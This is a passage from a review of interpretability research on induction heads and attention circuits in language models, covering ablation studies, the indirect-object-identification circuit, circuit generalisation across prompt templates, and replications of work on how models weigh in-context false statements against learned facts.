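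*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* tested what a model predicts after a single repeated word. The prompt was 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. An induction head should raise the probability of the word that followed the repeated word in the list. The study averaged this probability over 5,000 shuffles of the list.

Removing the top 100 heads instead of only the highest-scoring one reduced the probability of the expected word from 4.3% to 1.4% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 0.42% to 0.02% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0.35% to 0.16% in Gemma-2-9b-it and from 0.07% to 0.06% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even with no heads removed, Llama made the expected word only slightly more probable than the other words in the list, although its heads attended to the right place in a long repeated block. The heads therefore matter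 in three of the four models, but a single match produces a far weaker prediction than a long match does.

Removing 100 random heads raised the probability of the expected word in every model except the base version of Gemma, so random heads were not a neutral comparison. The study suggests that some other heads normally work against this kind of copying. If so, comparing induction heads with random ones exaggerates the difference, because the two ablations move the result in opposite directions.

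Wang compared repeated text with ordinary text in GPT-2 small. Removing the five highest-scoring heads raised the loss by 7.44 nats per token in the second block of the repeated text and by 0.09 nats on passages from the Pile, about 80 times less.

Rarity explains only part of this gap. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text, also from the Pile, complete a two-token sequence that has already occurred in the same context. This share is far higher than the 6.4% that Arora and colleagues report because it includes common pairs. If the five heads acted only on such tokens, their average effect of 0.09 nats would mean about 0.3 nats per repeated pair. Wang's passages were 256 tokens long and probably contained fewer repeats, but even if the share were a tenth as large, the effect would be less than 3 nats per repeated pair.

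The model therefore seems to depend less on induction heads when a pair repeats in prose than when it repeats in a random block. One likely reason is that prose contains other clues to the next word. Another is that a word in prose may already have been followed by several different words, so an induction head could promote the wrong one.

### The same heads on natural and repeated passages

Random blocks and the Pile differ in both the amount of repetition and the kind of text. The mean-field study separated these factors by using web text in both conditions, comparing ordinary passages from OpenWebText with 128-token passages from the same collection shown twice.

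For each head in GPT-2 small, the study estimated what the head's output would be if it attended according to its average behaviour over a corpus. The deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between this estimate and the head's real output. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

On ordinary passages, the known induction heads had deviations in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads. In the second copy of a repeated passage, L5H1, L7H2, L7H10 and L6H9 had the four largest increases, between 0.48 and 0.64. All four are among the five heads Wang picked out using random tokens. Their response to repetition therefore does not depend on the text being random.

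Someone who surveyed only ordinary passages could easily have missed these heads, though this depends on the averaging method. When the study averaged each head's output over all occurrences of a token before computing the deviation, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 rose into the top twenty on ordinary text, but L5H1 and L7H2 did not.

The deviations show that the heads' outputs change, but not that the model's predictions depend on the change. A separate experiment replaced each head's output with its estimated average. GPT-2's loss rose by 9.19 nats on repeated random tokens and by 2.36 nats on web text, but fell by 0.82 nats on random tokens without repetition. GPT-2 needs attention that responds to context on both web text and repeated random tokens, but much more on the latter, where only the repetition makes the next token predictable. Because the experiment replaced the outputs of all 144 heads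 together, it does not show how much of either increase is due to induction heads.

### Repetition that the prompt does not ask for

Language models sometimes fall into loops, repeating the same sentence. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) examines whether these loops depend on the same heads as deliberate copying.

Pythia-1.4B generated text from the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from the Pile, always using its most probable next token. In 82% of cases, it ended up in a loop. Each loop was used to make two prompts. The natural prompt was the original text up to the point where the loop began, and the induced prompt was the looping passage written out twice. Both led the model to generate the same repeated passage, so the words it produced could not explain any difference in results between them.

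A linear map was trained to turn each head's output into a prediction over the vocabulary. The head's contribution was then estimated by how strongly this prediction favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it.

L4H4 and L9H9 promoted the loop after both natural and induced prompts. After a natural prompt, their contributions rose abruptly at the second cycle, when the text first contained enough repetition to copy from. L8H12 promoted the loop after natural prompts but worked against it after induced ones, while L10H2 contributed substantially only after induced prompts. Many heads also made small contributions to natural loops. In induced loops, most heads contributed almost nothing and a few worked against the loop.

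Mahaut and Franzon conclude that natural loops may begin with one mechanism and also involve a copying mechanism once the text has repeated. The model's confidence fits this account. It was high from the first cycle of a natural loop, but in an induced loop it started low and was much higher after the second cycle.

The evidence for separate sets of heads is only suggestive. The study did not ablate the heads, so it cannot show that L8H12 sustains natural loops or that L10H2 sustains induced ones. It selected heads with the highest or lowest values in one condition, which tends to exaggerate differences between conditions. The induced prompt also omits the text that preceded the loop, so the prompts differ in more than the source of the repetition. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. Ablating L8H12 and L10H2 under both kinds of prompt, with new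 sentences, would be a more direct test.

### Runs of a single token

Mahaut and Franzon excluded loops of one token, such as "the the the the". These loops are very different inputs from a repeated block of varied tokens, partly because of attention sinks.

An attention sink is a position that receives attention regardless of its content, most often the first one in the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no position holds useful information. In GPT-2 small, according to the mean-field study, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend mainly to the start-of-text marker from at least 90% of positions. Wang placed such a marker before a repeated block, which keeps the usual sink available.

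In a varied block, the value vectors at different positions differ, so it matters where a head attends. In a run of one token, the difference can vanish completely. Consider a model such as Pythia, which uses position only when it calculates attention weights, and suppose that the run has nothing before it. In the first layer, every position has the same value vector v. The weighted sum at position i is then

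$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v = v \sum_j A_{ij} = v$$

whatever the weights are. The first position can attend only to itself, so it also receives v. Since every position starts with the same vector and receives the same addition, all positions remain identical after the first layer, and the argument repeats in every later layer. Any internal feature that normally marks the first position as a sink now appears at every position, and attention that would have gathered at the start can spread along the run.

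When the input is one token repeated, the model's prediction is the same after one token as after a hundred, so this input cannot reveal induction. Replacing a head's output with its average over the run would change nothing, because the output is the same everywhere. A start-of-text marker or any other text before the run breaks the exact equality, as do the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its tokens. Even then, a head has the same word to copy whether it attends to the current token, the previous token or any earlier one in the run, so the copied word does not show which token the head attends to.

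The induction score has the same problem when the block is a single token. N is then 1, so N + k and k + 1 are the same position, and the formula can't distinguish an induction head from a head that attends to the current token. Single-token runs may be useful for studying attention sinks, but identifying induction requires a varied block.

### How much in-context learning depends on copying

Olsson and colleagues used the repeated-block definition to support the much broader hypothesis that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more context. They ablated heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models. They rated their evidence for this hypothesis as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as correlational in large models.

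Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the Pile. For the second model, called Hapax, they left out of the loss every token that completed a two-token sequence already present in the context. These tokens stayed in Hapax's input, but predicting them correctly did not lower the loss, so training did not directly encourage copying.

The change weakened copying without eliminating it. On blocks of 25 random tokens shown twice, Hapax's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. Hapax also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The researchers then gave both models tasks with five worked examples in the prompt. In 28 of the tasks, such as picking an item from a list, the answer appeared in the question. Hapax did significantly worse on 17 of these and significantly better on two.

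The models differed significantly on 21 of the 34 tasks that required a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, and Hapax did better on 13 of them. It scored 42.3% on capitals, compared with 29.6% for the other model, and 78.8% on past tenses, compared with 54.6%. But it scored 15.8% to the other model's 64.1% on classifying sentiment, where only a few labels are possible and the right one often appears in the worked examples. When the researchers removed examples that contained the correct answer, Hapax did better on 20 of the 21 tasks with significant differences.

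This is good evidence that a model can learn to generalise from examples while its ability to copy is weak, but it does not show that Hapax learns from context better than an ordinary model. Hapax was trained only on tokens that did not continue a repeated pair, which removed the reward for copying and may also have taught it to avoid repetition. Its accuracy on repeated WikiText passages fell as training continued, which fits this explanation. A tendency to avoid repetition would help whenever the answer is absent from the prompt, as in the control with no correct answers in the examples.

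The experiment also doesn't show what induction heads do in a model trained in the usual way. A network whose training never strongly rewarded copying may have learned other ways to do the same tasks. Ablating heads in the ordinary model would test the mechanism that model uses, but it would face the same problem with backup heads that appeared in GPT-2-medium.

The choice of tokens also affected the standard measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th. Hapax did worse than the ordinary model on this measure over all texts, but slightly better when Şahin and colleagues kept only texts in which neither token could be copied. Much of the ordinary model's apparent advantage came from repetition in the texts. The measure can still detect induction, but it cannot show how well a model uses context in other ways unless texts without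 copyable tokens at those positions are scored separately.

### Evidence that the test finds useful heads

Despite these problems, heads that score well on random blocks often matter on other text too. The mean-field study compared each head's induction score on random tokens with its deviation on ordinary web text at 19 points during the training of Pythia-160m. Before induction heads formed, the two measures were unrelated. As the heads formed, the rank correlation across the model's 144 heads rose to 0.71, so the heads that learned to handle random repeats were largely the ones whose output on ordinary text had become hardest to predict from averages. The correlation later declined, probably because other heads had begun to respond to context in different ways.

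*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* provides causal evidence from a task that models had to infer from examples. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to produce the copy of the last list. Removing heads with high induction scores reduced performance more than removing random heads did. The study tested only Llama and Qwen, because Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. The prompts still contain arbitrary symbols repeated verbatim, so the result extends the original finding only a little.

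*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the OLMoE study described in the previous section, is the more convincing case. Using synthetic input, it found heads that did the same job in human-written text, where ablating them did far more damage than ablating random heads from the same layers. The study scored only positions where induction could supply the next token, so long stretches of prose with nothing to copy did not dilute the effect.

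## Tests on fixed sentence templates

A sentence template gives the model grammatical English rather than a repeated block of random tokens, so researchers can study tasks such as working out who receives a gift. The risk is that a head may depend on the template's fixed wording.

The most closely studied example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the task that the 26-head circuit described earlier performs. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause.

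### The proposed algorithm and its heads

Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit works in three steps. It identifies the names so far (Mary, John and John), removes any name that has occurred more than once (John), and outputs the name that remains (Mary). They found the heads by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads that changed the logits directly, then for heads that changed where those heads attended, and so on. They named each group after its apparent job:

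- Duplicate token heads (L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0) act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads, including L5H5 and L6H9, send the same signal by another route. They attend to the token after the first "John", using information that previous token heads (L2H2 and L4H11) have placed there.
- S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the second "John" and reduce the attention that the next group pays to "John". The S stands for "subject".
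- Name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggested that this hedges the model's predictions, though later work attributes a broader role to L10H7. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over.

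The induction heads have an unexpected role in this task, where later heads use their output as information about where "John" first occurred. Two of the induction heads passed the repeated-random-token test for both attention and copying, but copying the token after the first "John" would promote "went", which does not help complete this sentence. The random-token test identified the heads correctly but did not show what they contribute to this task.

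### What the templates hold constant

Every IOI prompt contains two different names, and exactly one of them occurs twice. The repeated name always belongs to the giver and is the subject of the last clause. The name slots also stay in the same places within a template.

Several rules therefore give the right answer on every prompt. The model could output the name that occurs once, the name that is not the subject of the last clause, or the name that was not mentioned most recently. High accuracy on these prompts cannot show which rule the model follows.

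Interventions suggest that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. When the first "John" was in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When only the name changed, it fell by less than 8% as much. The templates offer very few positions for the heads to pass on.

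To separate the rules, a researcher can repeat the other name as well. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model's mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

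The result supports the claim that GPT-2 small uses repetition to choose between the names. But the model still gave "Mary" the higher probability in more than three quarters of the prompts, even though the three-step algorithm would have removed both names. Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts, so they did not learn what their circuit would do.

### The circuit outperforms the model

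Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both on 200 prompts of each kind. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before the last clause, so "Mary" occurs twice. Their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. If the circuit suppressed the most repeated name, it would answer "John" on the TripleIO prompts.

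| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's confidence fell with each extra "Mary", while the circuit's stayed about the same. A circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so 259% is a worse result than 90%. But someone who looked only at the circuit's answers would have concluded that it generalised almost perfectly.

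Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how researchers test circuits. They called the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject. To run a circuit on its own, a researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. The IOI circuit consists of particular heads and connections at particular positions. In the original prompts, the second "John" was the only repeated name, so the circuit includes only the paths from that position into the duplicate token heads.

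On a DoubleIO prompt, the test determines which name the circuit favors by keeping only the second "John". The second "Mary" should also produce a signal that a name has been repeated, but the test overwrites that signal with an average. Only the signal about "John" reaches the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers away from "John", so the circuit favors "Mary".

The attention weights fit this explanation. In the full model, L3H0 (the head that Balogh first took for a Bloom filter) responds about equally to the two repetitions, but in the isolated circuit it responds much more to "John". The same change appears in two induction heads and in L8H6. In the full model, L8H6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

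S2 hacking is only a partial explanation. Heads L7H3 and L7H9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly. The three-step algorithm does not explain this preference.

### Searching again on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that matched the full model on the variants. Adding connections brought the circuit closer to the model but made it worse at the task. For DoubleIO, they restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which added 10 connections to the original 110. The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, or about 77% of the model's. For TripleIO, they added 10 more connections for the third "Mary", and the logit difference fell from 3.174 to 0.974, or about 79% of the model's.

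Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads and no others. This overlap is partly expected, because the search started from the original circuit and added to it. Better evidence comes from a separate search through all the model's heads, in which the original name mover and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects and no new name mover stood out. The new circuits reproduce less of the model's behaviour than the original circuit does on the original prompts, so they probably leave something out.

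Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, most of which do similar work on all three kinds of prompt. But the three-step algorithm generalises poorly, because it has no step for choosing between two repeated names. That choice seems to depend partly on word order. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and L2H2 attends more strongly to whichever name came first. The original templates repeated only one name, so researchers using them had no reason to look for such a preference.

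### Failures that an average can hide

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own template. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \parallel C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives it 0.1, that token alone contributes about 2.

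One test paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 other sentences that supplied the replacement activations, for a total of a million pairs. The divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the replacement sentence.

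These pairs are a harsher test than the original because the replacement sentence could mention a different place and object. When both sentences had the same place and object, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. In the worst of these cases, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or took a name from the replacement sentence.

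The average can be good despite such failures because the failing prompts may be rare. The template has only eight possible objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Suppose all are equally common, and a circuit matches the model exactly on seven of them but gives the two names equal logits when the object is a kiss. Its mean logit difference would be 87.5% of the model's, close to the 87% Wang and colleagues reported. The real circuit's failures are less clear-cut, but its score does not rule out a failure of this size.

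Averaging logit differences can also hide errors that cancel out. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 higher than the model's on half the prompts and 2 lower on the other half, the two averages match exactly. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it does not show whether the circuit ranks "them" above both.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects often appeared among the worst cases. They suggest that heads outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to words such as "kiss" and "necklace". They support this with further analysis, but their ten worst pairs are weak evidence for it. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, and four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin. The other four involve a basketball.

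The ten pairs also all describe a man giving something to a woman, and the names in the replacement sentence are all typically male. The failures might therefore depend on the gender of the names. A researcher could test this by varying the object and the genders separately while keeping the replacement sentence the same.

Circuits found with templates can be robust. The same study tested another GPT-2 small circuit on prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which the model should continue with a number above 94. Even on the ten worst pairs of prompt and replacement sentence, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction. As theory would predict, the two diverged most when the prompt allowed very few numbers and the replacement sentence allowed almost all of them.

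Finding rare failures takes a fairly large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher who draws 1,049 independent prompts and takes the 99.5th percentile of the divergences has a 95% chance of getting a value at or above the true 99th percentile. This guarantee covers only prompts that the template can generate, so it doesn't extend to prompts with an object outside the template's eight.

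### Different templates can give different circuits

The IOI variants changed one sentence frame slightly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared a wider range of templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They used IOI, the task with years, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must produce a verb that matches the noun in number.

For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from different templates and found a separate circuit for every prompt. They scored each connection in the model by how much it contributed as the input moved gradually from a corrupted prompt to the clean one, then kept the connections with the largest scores. To compare two circuits with sets of connections E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, they used the Jaccard index,

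$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits with 800 connections each, 100 of them shared, have an index of 100/1,500, or about 0.07.

In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits for templates in different groups had almost no overlap. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

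They also showed that a circuit found on one prompt can favour the wrong verb form on another. Their score was the total probability of verbs with the correct number minus the total for verbs with the wrong number. On "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb, the full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072. A circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" scored −0.224 on the same prompt. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126.

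Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They add that a researcher who changes a model's behaviour by adjusting a known circuit cannot be sure how this will affect untested phrasings.

But the agreement templates differ in more than phrasing. In six of the 15 pairs of singular and plural templates, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". In the other nine, it comes earlier, as in the sentence about senators. The model has to carry the noun's number to a later position only in those nine, a task that attention heads perform. If the two groups follow this division, the low overlap would reflect two different computations that linguists both call agreement. Listing the templates in each group, with the position of the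 noun in each template, would show whether they do.

The overlap is sometimes larger. Wu and colleagues studied models trained on computer code, including sparse models, whose training had set most parameters to zero in the hope of producing simpler circuits. For a task that required the right closing quotation mark, the average index between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a similar sparse one. For a task about branches in Python code, both models averaged 0.39. Circuits for different templates therefore shared a good part of their connections, but sparsity did not merge them.

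Low overlap alone also does not establish that the mechanisms differ. In the example with an index of 0.07, the 100 shared connections might carry most of the signal and the remaining 1,400 very little. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the components found with one template while running the model on another, because comparing lists of connections cannot show how much each one matters.

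### An agreement circuit that transfers

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B using a single template, with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, L13H7. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number at the subject's position. L13H7 carries that information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

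Yao and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, as a difference in log-probability. On new sentences from the template, this preference averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced it by 78%, to 0.76. They call this percentage necessity. They then replaced the activations with those from the same sentence with the subject's number reversed. This moved the preference to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that results from changing the subject itself. They call this second percentage sufficiency.

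They repeated both tests on sentences that had played no part in finding the circuit:

| Kind of sentence | Number of sentence pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (the original template) | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's own action | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause in which someone else acts on the subject | 192 | 76% | 80% |
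| Nothing between subject and verb that could mislead | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from WikiText | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The WikiText result is the most persuasive, because those sentences did not come from a template. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs and with most other changes that Yao and colleagues made. It failed when they added an adverb at the end of a template, which matters because adverbs often come just before verbs in ordinary English. Copying activations from the simplest sentences into other templates also had little effect.

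These findings can be reconciled with those of Wu and colleagues, since a model could use the same main route for many templates and supplement it differently in each. Yao and colleagues looked for one strong route and tested whether it still mattered elsewhere, whereas Wu and colleagues compared everything that scored highly on each prompt. Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. L15H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal, and both are outside the circuit.

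The two studies also examined different models, and Pythia-1B has roughly eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Neither study ran the other's test. One could find a circuit like Yao and colleagues' in GPT-2 small, then intervene on it in both of Wu and colleagues' groups of templates. This would show whether the groups really have no main route in common.

### Heads for ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott's study of ambiguous nouns suggests that model size might matter. Neither of the two candidate heads in Pythia-14M consistently attended to the word that clarified a noun's meaning when the wording changed. Almost entirely different sets of heads attended to the verb in "He swung the bat" and to the first noun in "The pond was drained".

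Pythia-410M has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia-14M, and some of them were much less sensitive to the sentence frame. L0H6 and L0H13 attended to the clue whether or not other words separated it from the ambiguous word, and whether it was a verb or a noun. These heads seem to respond to something closer to the function the researchers had in mind.

However, the ablation results differed between the two models. In Pythia-14M, disabling the candidate heads lowered the share of variation in human ratings that the model could explain by about 0.03, from only 0.15 in the intact model. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott gave every head a score that combined its attention across the different frames with how closely that attention followed the model's improvement during training, then disabled the six highest-scoring heads. The average reduction across layers was about 0.001, and there was no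 reliable effect in the layer that best matched the ratings.

The heads with a clear effect when ablated had attention tied to the frame. The larger model's heads had attention that transferred, but disabling them had almost no measurable effect. Other heads in that model may perform the same function and compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The ablations used only the original sentences, so they cannot show whether the effect of the larger model's heads also transfers.

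## Re-examining a finding from prompts that repeat a false statement

L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that counteract the name movers in IOI sentences, are also central to a finding about how GPT-2 small handles false statements. Two groups at the University of Amsterdam re-tested the finding in 2025 with altered prompts. They shared a co-author and reused the original data, so they are not fully independent of each other.

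### The original finding

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model chooses between a fact it learned in training and a false statement in its prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can give the true answer, "Apple", or repeat the false one, "Google". For each of two models, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible false alternatives. GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 4% of its prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%.

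To find the heads responsible, they converted each head's output into logits and compared its contributions to the two answers. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (the IOI name movers) favoured the false answer, as did L10H10. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer and supplied about 70% of the total contribution towards it. All six heads attended mainly to the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the logit of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple".

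The researchers then strengthened these two heads. At the last position i, they multiplied the attention weight on the position j of the false answer by a factor α and left the other weights alone. The head's weighted sum becomes

$$r_i' = r_i + (\alpha - 1)\,A_{ij}\,v_j$$

so with α = 5 the head adds four extra copies of whatever it normally takes from "Google". A weight of 0.6 would become 3, far above the maximum of 1 that a head can normally give. The intervention therefore shows what the head can do when pushed, which may differ from what it usually does.

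Setting α = 5 raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small. Strengthening three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. Disabling L10H7 and L11H10 lowered GPT-2's share from 4.13% to 0.65%, so at their normal strength the two heads made the true answer win on only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts.

### Copying as an explanation

In these prompts, the second sentence repeats the first up to the missing word. An induction head would predict "Google" because "Google" followed the same words earlier, regardless of whether the statement was true or what "Redefine" means. L7H2 and L7H10 together account for 75% of layer 7's push towards the false answer, and both are among the five heads that Wang identified using repeated random tokens. Random tokens don't state anything true or false, so these heads can copy without a false statement.

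Ortu and colleagues knew that copying was involved and cited earlier work describing L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress it. But they presented the results as a contest between recalling a fact and adapting to a counterfactual statement, and they measured success as "factual recall". Their prompts cannot be used to tell whether a head acts against false statements or against copying in general. They acknowledged that the prompts were simple and planned to study how the findings depended on prompt structure.

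Other models also favour words from the prompt when the prompt contains nothing false. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher probability to tokens that had appeared earlier, even when the earlier text was random. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) gives an example in which a true sentence about Tokyo makes "Tokyo" more likely as the answer to a later prompt about China. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, however, false context had a significantly larger effect than other context, so repetition may not explain the whole effect.

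### What the replication reproduced

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first checked the data. Ortu and colleagues had said that they kept only facts the model completed correctly when no false statement came first, but the true answer was the top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts.

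If GPT-2 has not learned who developed the iPhone, its choice of "Google" cannot show how the prompt and a learned fact each influence its answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found this problem in a related experiment in *Memory vs. Context?*. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters rarely named a book's real author after a false statement, but they could not name the author without it either.

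Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets of prompts and filtered them again for each model. They kept a prompt only if the model knew the fact and, after the false statement, predicted one of the two answers. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. The main results held in both models. Attention contributed more to the choice than the other layers did, a few heads had most of the influence, and the heads favouring the true answer did so by suppressing the false one. In GPT-2 small, the intervention raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original change from 4% to 50%, so the faulty filter had not created the effect.

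As part of their original account, Ortu and colleagues proposed that early layers store the true answer at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". Dotsinski and colleagues found no support for this in Pythia-6.9B, either in their own results or in the original ones.

### Turning the repeated sentence into a question

The most informative change removed the verbatim repetition. Dotsinski and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the second sentence as a question, giving prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They also replaced "Redefine" with five other openings. For each version, they multiplied the same two attention weights in GPT-2 small by 5, which they call an ablation even though it strengthens the heads.

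The table gives shares of all prompts, calculated from the reported counts. The reported shares leave out prompts on which the model gave neither answer.

| Prompt | True answer before | False answer before | True answer after | False answer after | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" (original) | 5.0% | 95.0% | 44.6% | 52.1% | 3.3% |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 93.3% | 46.6% | 48.3% | 5.1% |
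| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 96.1% | 30.9% | 65.3% | 3.9% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 98.2% | 29.9% | 67.1% | 3.0% |
| "Validate" | 6.2% | 93.1% | 47.4% | 47.1% | 5.6% |
| "Verify" | 4.2% | 95.4% | 40.8% | 54.6% | 4.6% |
| "Redefine" with a question | 49.8% | 50.2% | 63.5% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question raised the share of true answers to almost half without any intervention, slightly more than the intervention achieved on the original prompts. Much of GPT-2's apparent preference for the false statement therefore depended on the prompt's format. The comparison is inexact because the question set has only 4,329 prompts and covers a somewhat different selection of facts. Across 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the wording of the query alone could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by tens of percentage points.

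The intervention reduced the rate of false answers by 43 percentage points in the original format and 46 in the question format. The rate of true answers rose by 40 points in the original format but only 14 in the question format, where the model then gave neither answer to about a third of prompts. The published figure of 94% true answers for questions after the intervention excludes those prompts, so it does not show this difference. The heads suppress the false answer in both formats, but suppressing it does not reliably make the model recall the fact.

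Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, varied the sentence structure less drastically. They wrote each of the two sentences in a prompt in one of three ways: the original wording, "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". They tested all nine combinations on the original 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. When the two sentences had the same structure, the model gave the true answer on 0.1% to 4.1% of prompts before the intervention and 29% to 50% after it. When the structures differed, it did so on 3% to 22% before and 56% to 77% after.

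The intervention worked in all nine combinations. These prompts reduce the repetition, but each still repeats the words immediately before the answer ("was developed by"), so an induction head could still find a match. The question format removes that local match, which may be why the two experiments give such different gains for the true answer.

Campregher and colleagues also set the two attention weights to zero, which cut the number of true answers by 77% to 93% in every combination. This is better evidence that GPT-2 normally uses these heads than the fivefold increase is, because it does not push the weights beyond their usual range. Neither group reports setting the weights to zero for the question format.

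### Changing the opening word

GPT-2 predicted the false answer slightly more often when the prompt opened with "Fact Check" instead of "Redefine". If it had understood "Redefine" as an instruction to accept a new fact, "Fact Check" should have made it more sceptical. The false answer was the top prediction on at least 93% of prompts with every opening. Dotsinski and colleagues changed only the opening of the same 6,098 prompts, so the comparison suggests that copying is a better explanation than any response to the instruction.

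The intervention's effect varied with the opening. The share of true answers rose by about 41 points with "Validate" and by 28 with "Fact Check" and "Review". Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that some openings encourage copying more than others, and that the intervention amplifies the difference.

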